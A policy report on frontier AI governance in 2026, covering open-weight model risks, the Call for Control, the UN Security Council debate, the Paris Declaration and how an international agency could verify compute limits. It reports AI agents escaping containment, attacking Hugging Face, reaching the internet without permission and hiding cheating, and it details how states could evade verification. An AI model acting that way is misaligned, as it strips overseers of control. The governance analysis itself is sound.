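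Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated. He told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The record since April supports his point about speed. By November, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and anyone could already download a model that builds attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

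That record is awkward for supporters of both restrictions and repairs. Restrictions gave defenders less than five months, and defenders used only part of that time. Still, the two strategies depend on each other more than their supporters tend to admit. Delay without repairs only postpones the harm, and repairs take time, which restrictions can provide. The balance should also differ by subject. Developing a new vaccine or building a stockpile of medicines can take years, and filtering seems to work reasonably well for biology, so there is a good case for expecting developers to filter material on that subject and for holding back a model that is dangerous without filtering. For hacking, filtering is unlikely to help much and rivals catch up within months, so money spent on faster repairs will probably do more good than further restrictions.

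### American and Chinese policy on open release

No American export rule specifically restricts publishing model weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly to keep other countries from building on Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still wants American companies to release more of them, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Each man's position suits his company's business, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic may gain Claude customers if people can't get them.

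GLM-5.3 has made US officials less comfortable with open models. On the day it launched, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate such models. But the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open-source models yet, according to The Next Web. The House report in November recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies on lasting rules.

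A US ban on Chinese models could protect companies from hidden faults or from dependence on a Chinese supplier, but it would not stop criminals who already have the files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Chips are one such chokepoint, though controlling them affects future models rather than those already released.

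In China, open release is government policy. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report, which describes cheap models as a way to make other countries dependent on China. Some new licences are stricter, requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

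On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding software flaws. Technology that a developer has already published as open source would be exempt, and so would use over the internet, EconoTimes reports. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to install flaw-finding AI for a single foreign customer, but not to supply a model it had already published as open source. The draft does not make clear whether the ministries could stop a developer from publishing a new model. The consultation closed on 15 November, and neither ministry appears to have issued the final list by early December.

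Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch to finish safety tests and security work, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after the weights were released. Open-source maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Anthropic reported. A longer delay, during which several countries' cybersecurity agencies could use the model, would give defenders part of what Anthropic's partners had in the spring, and Z.ai could still publish the weights afterwards.

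## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3's weights, and foreign governments had no say. In autumn 2026, two overlapping groups of countries, most of them without a leading AI company, used diplomacy to seek more influence over such decisions. On 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 20 other leaders signed. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration signed by governments and AI companies.

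### Three requests in the Call for Control

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

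The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" tests, but a company can impose a test only on itself and can later drop it. Making tests compulsory for every developer would require a law, and the leaders do not ask for one.

They also don't promise to do anything themselves. The Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't define a serious incident or a threshold. Its central principle, that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, commits nobody to much. China's account of the Shenzhen summit in November used almost the same words.

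The request for shared incident reports is the easiest to carry out because signatories would not have to wait for a new institution. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, and other signatories could negotiate the confidentiality agreements that the AI Act requires for such exchanges.

The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined overnight or the article counted the Commission twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that France's absence did not necessarily mean that it opposed the Call, which stayed open for other leaders to sign.

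### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting as that month's president. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel had recently described the attack on Hugging Face in a brief, about two months after the attack. Australia's prime minister did not disclose the June intrusion into his country's health statistics service until the day of the meeting.

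Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. This went further than anything Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic is reported to have proposed. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's account of the meeting.

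| Speaker | Standards and testing | Incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | No company should build a system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe |
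| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

All three wanted governments to hear about serious incidents. They differed more over who should decide whether a model is safe. A licensing authority could refuse permission, but a common test only produces a result for someone else to act on.

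The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But within days the White House announced the incident channel with China. Washington seems to object to permanent global institutions more than to exchanging warnings with another government.

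China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a technological "clique" that forces others to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. China has long wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, so an institution open to all UN members might suit it. Compulsory testing before release would suit it less, because Chinese developers would also have to comply.

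Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company leaders' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France also wanted rules made within the UN and a global mechanism for AI governance. France had not signed the Call, but its position is close to the Call's third request. Russia's representative argued that each state should decide on its own controls.

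These positions make it unlikely that the Council will create an institution, since the United States and Russia can both veto its resolutions. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so it could set one up, as it did with the scientific panel, but it could not force states or companies to cooperate. An agency that neither the United States nor China joined would have access to few of the places where developers train frontier models.

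### The three parts of the Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration partly avoids this problem because American companies signed it. The French presidency published the same text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the Call for Control as one of its forerunners.

The first part of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) covers evaluation. The signatories agree to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, focused on loss of control and on misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, software tools, risk assessments and results.

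A government without its own testers could use the repository to compare models and learn how to test them. But the signatories do not say who decides which findings are sensitive. If each developer or institute decides for itself, it will probably withhold the results on weapons and hacking that other governments need most. The repository would also have to omit many test questions to keep them out of training data.

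The second part concerns accountability. The signatories commit to ensuring strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds nothing in countries that have no such standards. Developers also promise to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which the EU's reporting rules may not cover. But developers don't say what would lead them to shut a model down. When OpenAI had a security problem on 5 July, it made repairs and restarted its tests, and it could do the same again under the declaration.

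In the third part, on warnings, the signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" and want companies and governments to share timely information about serious incidents and "precursor signals" of serious harm. OpenAI's team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, which would probably count as such a signal. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help, so OpenAI would still have been free to keep its observations to itself.

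### What the signatories promised

The verbs in the Paris text separate promises from statements of value.

| Who | Action | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive results and create a repository | "Agree" |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit" |
| Developers | Build shutdown mechanisms | "Commit" |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation | "Commit", but only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements |
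| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | "Commit" |
| Governments | Make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | "Recognize the need" |
| Developers | Address the removal of safeguards from open-weight models | "Acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it |
| All signatories | Share warnings of serious incidents | "Recognize the value" |

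None of these promises has a deadline or a penalty, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to check compliance. The whistleblower channels are the easiest to check, because an employee can find out whether a government has opened one. They could also be the most useful, because someone inside a company can report a danger that its management has missed or decided not to disclose.

The declaration's promise on independent evaluation changes little. Under the existing arrangements, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain and Anthropic have both now signed the declaration, but its wording would let the company do the same again. It also would not stop the White House from asking American companies to keep models from British testers, since the US government did not sign.

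### Who signed

The table compares the Call's launch list with the Paris signatories that the Dutch government published on 10 November.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the European Commission |
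| Only the Paris Declaration | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
| Neither | The United States, China, India, South Korea and most other countries |

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not among them. The Frontier Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, had wider support, including from Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (Z.ai).

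Reports differ on who signed in Paris. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. That count leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is better evidence for the governments, and those three may have joined after the first announcement. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left off the Dutch list by mistake.

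Macron exaggerated when he wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments "from all". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but his government did not sign.

### Whether the declaration lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration is too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so a developer could publish an alarming test result, release the model anyway and still keep its word. CeSIA had helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross, but the Paris signatories did not agree on any.

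Even the voluntary Seoul commitments were firmer in some respects. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels, though each company set its own levels.

Defenders of the Paris text can reply that voluntary agreements have often come before binding rules. Less than two years after the Seoul summit, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders. After Chernobyl the following year, governments drew on them to write the binding convention on early notification.

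But those guidelines were useful to the negotiators because they already covered which events to report and what information to send. The Paris signatories leave such details for later, so a legislature would have little text to copy. Voluntary promises may also never become binding. Developers first promised to let Britain's institute test their models in November 2023, and three years later it still has no legal right to do so. CeSIA's criticism is therefore fair for now. The reply will be more convincing if the signatories agree on a definition of a reportable incident and a date for opening the repository.

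### Steps taken since

The clearest step so far involves only two countries, Britain and Norway. On 12 November, they agreed to explore sharing best practices in security, testing and evaluation between Britain's institute and AI Norway, a government body, and exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Norway has no frontier developer, so it could learn a good deal from this. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations.

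Norway has also made frontier AI safety its main priority for 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the Norwegian government was already working on a national AI safety strategy in October. As of early December, the Paris signatories do not appear to have opened the repository or set up a new alert system.

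UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further than the Call in a non-binding appeal to the Security Council on 24 November. He asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and for work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Britain's G20 presidency may be the next serious test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for global principles and standards, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports. On 30 November he urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, and President Trump rejects global AI rules,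 according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). If Britain presses him, it also risks losing its testers' early access to American models, which depends on Washington's consent.

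## How an international agency could check compliance

The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, enable verification, which means checking that a party follows an agreed rule without having to trust it. No international agency does this for frontier AI. Researchers have worked out in some detail how one could, but much of the equipment does not exist yet.

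Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without first notifying an agency and letting it test the model. At the speeds assumed in the section on chips, breaking this rule would take about 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips running for 90 days. A developer could do this in a data centre the agency knows about, by lying about what the chips are doing, or in one the agency doesn't know about.

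Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the agency's work into four claims that it would have to confirm:

- Each declared training run happened as the developer described it.
- The test results are genuine and belong to the model that the developer trained.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rule.

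Anyone who wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so the system is only as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Policing smaller activities would intrude on ordinary businesses and eventually on home computers.

### Declaring chips and data centres

The agency would begin with a register of who owns which AI chips and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, look for a random sample of the listed chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any.

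Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over tracking data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so an agency could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central list. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agency could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 runs of the size in the example, although many of these chips probably belong to small owners with nothing to hide.

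### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, which compute about as fast as H200s, draws around 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They warn that the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

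Smaller data centres are harder to spot. The cooling equipment at a data centre with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can help the agency identify data centres, because they use almost as much power at night as during the day, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, and the agency would need the local power company to hand over its records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

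These limits assume that no government is trying to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within that range. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether an agency could detect a data centre on the seabed.

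### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four claims, so any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify the rule by itself. Using several would protect the agency if one failed. The development times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | How it works | What exists today | What is missing |
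|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Basic versions, already common | Protection against tampering by states: at least two years, then more than a year to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Proposed designs | Devices that both sides trust: one to two years to develop, then about a year to make and install |
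| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors show how hard the chips worked, and a trusted data centre repeats samples of the work | Ordinary meters | Tamper-proof enclosures, trusted data centres and tests for faked work: probably years of research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Similar programmes in finance | Protection from the employee's own government |
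| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | A precedent in chemical weapons inspections | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | A way to share evidence without exposing its source |

Governments could start on the last three layers almost at once. Baker and colleagues expect people to find ways around the first three until there has been much more research and testing. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known sites as unfinished. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. An early agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive than a later one, which would make it harder for governments to accept.

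American companies design most of the best AI chips, so China would worry that a monitoring feature gave US intelligence a backdoor. Chinese regulators raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Network taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are simpler than frontier chips and would be easier for engineers from both countries to inspect.

### Checking a training run without seeing the weights

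A developer won't show its model weights to inspectors who might copy them. One solution is to repeat small parts of the training in a place that neither side controls alone.

While training the model, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights. It calculates a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but can't be used to reconstruct it. It sends the agency these hashes, along with hashes of the training data and code, so it can't later show the agency different files without being detected.

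The agency then picks one interval of the training at random. The developer takes the saved weights from the start of that interval, along with the data and code, to a small data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly guard. The computers there check the files against the hashes, repeat the training for that interval and compare the result with the next saved copy. Inspectors learn only whether the two match, and the staff then wipe the machines.

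The comparison must allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently each time. It also takes a lot of computing power. If the 90-day run in the example consists of 300 intervals, each lasts 7.2 hours. Repeating one in full on 1,000 chips would take almost ten days, so inspectors would probably repeat only a few minutes of it.

A match shows that the developer did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else. The agency therefore has to account for all the time the chips were available. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 4.5 million chip-days in 90 days, and the forbidden run needs 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 4.2 million of those chip-days, the remaining 300,000 are only about a tenth of what the run needs. But ten data centres with the same gap would have enough unexplained chip-days for the run, so the agency has to add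 up the gaps across all the sites that one developer or government might use together.

A developer could also hide other work by overstating how much computing time a permitted run needed. It might report that the run kept every chip busy for a month when efficient code would have taken two weeks, and use the remaining two weeks for something else. To catch this, inspectors need to know how long the run should have taken and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved research problems.

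A simpler method, which Scher and Thiergart find especially promising, is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. The agency could allow 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still run a model for customers, because text takes up little space. But groups training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, one full exchange at 10 megabits a second would take more than seven days, the same time it would take to steal the weights at that speed. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, though new training methods that exchange less data would make it less effective.

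*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If the agency later asks, the operator must show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. It does not detect undeclared chips, which the paper leaves out of its scope.

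The rule in the example also requires testing. The agency could run its tests inside a sealed environment on the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, then use a hash to confirm that the model the developer later sells is the one it tested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect such an environment from a determined state. Even a fully secure environment would prove only that the agency had tested the right model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged tests can't yet certify a model as safe.

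### The odds of catching a forbidden run

Inspectors don't need to check everything. Suppose they check 1% of all work intervals at random, and a forbidden run spans 300 intervals. They have a 99% chance of missing any given interval, so

chance of catching the run = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

They would also probably catch it early, because the chance of catching it passes 50% after 69 intervals, or about three weeks, when the model is less than a quarter trained. The same formula works for counting chips. If 1% of a data centre's declared chips are missing, checking for 300 declared chips chosen at random will reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

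This assumes that inspectors recognise a forbidden interval whenever they check one. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection falls to 78%. Inspectors could also raise false alarms. An agency that checked 1% of the intervals in 100 data centres would make about 1,200 checks a year. If 1% of checks on honest developers looked suspicious, it would have to investigate about 12 false alarms a year, each of which could cause a diplomatic dispute.

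Undeclared chips do far more damage to these odds, because inspectors can't sample work they don't know about.

| Share of the forbidden run on declared chips | Intervals that inspectors could check | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 95% |
| Half | 150 | 78% |
| One tenth | 30 | 26% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

Checking ten times as many intervals would raise the third figure to 96% but leave the last at zero. An agency should therefore not spend its whole budget on sophisticated checks at known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals gave most attention to monitoring known chips and less to finding hidden ones.

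### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret data centre needs people to build and run it, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government would also choose people it trusts and could threaten their families, so the real figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are.

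Rewards and protection could encourage more whistleblowers to come forward. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in penalties and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

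Once the agency has a tip, it needs access to the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No state has ever used this right. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the host would demand one in return. An AI agency would be stronger if its own staff could order such inspections.

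Governments can gather intelligence without the permission of the country they are watching. American and Soviet arms control treaties allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and similar means, and forbade both from interfering with this monitoring. But other countries can't easily check a secret source, and intelligence can be wrong, as American and British claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003. An agency could use intelligence to decide where to send inspectors, but it should not declare a violation based on intelligence alone.

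### Why fixed thresholds weaken

The section on open models uses the estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months and 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same dangers, and sites with less computing could then break the rule.

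| Training run | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to secretly finish a training run at today's threshold. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site would need a month, and satellites would probably not notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. Chip tracking should remain effective for longer, because the agency can follow each new chip whatever the threshold. This is a reason to start the chip register early, since the agency may later have to search for any chip sold before the register begins.

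Scholefield and colleagues reviewed draft treaties and found that most provide for revisions. One draft would require members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At the rate above, with annual meetings, they would have to cut it by almost two thirds each time. Governments might not be able to agree on such cuts if they had already argued for months over the first threshold.

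### Limits on research

A treaty might also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because that research weakens the threshold. Scher lists 28 methods an agency might use to check compliance with such a ban. Checking is difficult because ideas and small experiments leave little trace. A study Scher cites found that developers needed no more than about eight H100 chips' worth of computing power for around half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

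Researchers have to test most ideas at a larger scale before relying on them, because many that work in small experiments fail in big ones. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still discover a technique on its own server, but it would risk exposure when it used the technique on chips the agency monitors.

An AI system could read all the code at declared companies and report only the suspicious parts, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Auditors could also work at these companies full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can do research that matters to frontier AI, few enough for an agency to know who most of them are.

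If the research became a crime, Scher guesses that the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Even at 10%, if progress slowed in proportion, the computing needed for a given ability would halve every 80 months instead of every eight. Scher calls the estimate speculative. It may also stop holding as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might expose it.

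A ban on research would also give governments reasons to read scientists' messages and search their homes. Scher acknowledges that officials could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A limit on large training runs affects a few companies with enormous data centres, so it is easier to check and less dangerous to civil liberties. Making that limit work first would be better than making an agreement depend on policing research.

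### Three designs and the treaty drafts

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, describes three international institutions that could work together.

The first, an International AI Agency, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would both share AI's benefits and monitor safeguards. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

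The second is the Secure Chips Agreement, the bargain described in the first section, in which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. It would start with a unique number for each chip and a register, then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips.

The third is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would train frontier models together in a few highly secure places. It would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb competing projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

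Draft treaties usually start from a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate training runs above levels ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. An agency could hardly verify compliance with the lowest threshold, since a single H200 could complete such a run in a month. Their own proposed treaty would have a network of safety institutes audit models, security and management above a threshold, with the power to halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

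| Design | Who would probably join | What a holdout gains | Main fear about espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Members of the institutes' network; China only if it had an equal role | Freedom from inspection while others slow down | Inspectors learn trade secrets |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that need American chips | Freedom from the rules, at the price of worse or fewer chips | Security features report to the country that designed the chip |
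| Allied partnership | American allies, if they get a real share of control | A reason to build a rival project | One spy reaches everyone's best work |
| Treaty with power to halt development | Countries without frontier developers | Time to catch up during a halt | Auditors see both models and security arrangements |

The Secure Chips Agreement offers the clearest reward for joining, but that reward is losing value. The United States has approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips to China without asking it to join any such system, and Chinese companies are making more of their own. The allied partnership would make verification easier among its members, because their large runs would happen in a few known buildings. But it would do little to reassure China, and a Chinese project outside the partnership most needs checking.

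Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend largely on ever more computing power, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites made huge data centres unnecessary. The same trends weaken a compute threshold.

An agency wouldn't need every country to join at the start. Most of the developers are in the United States and China, and a few other places, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, control essential parts of the chip supply. If these governments joined, others would struggle to obtain enough chips for a forbidden training run. A universal agency would be fairer to countries that only use AI, but a smaller one could later admit them and share its findings. The US government's opposition to global AI governance would be a problem for either.

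Someone also has to act when inspectors find a violation. The IAEA's main response is to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. An AI agreement between them would probably depend instead on each side's threat to stop complying if the other cheats. That threat works only if inspectors find the violation before the cheater has gained a decisive lead.

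### Demand from inside the industry

Many of the people such rules would bind are asking for the means to enforce them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, emphasises that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary; they did not ask for an immediate one.

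The statement explains that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be safer if they slowed down together. Verification can change that calculation by letting a company that holds back see whether its rivals do the same. After the Hugging Face incident, even OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading supporter of rapid progress, said the industry might have to pace development.

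In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

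*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).

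Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer severely inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous ability, as Häggström supposes, 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, while Amodei's recommended period would add 12 to 18 months. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does alone also supports the letter's point about competition.

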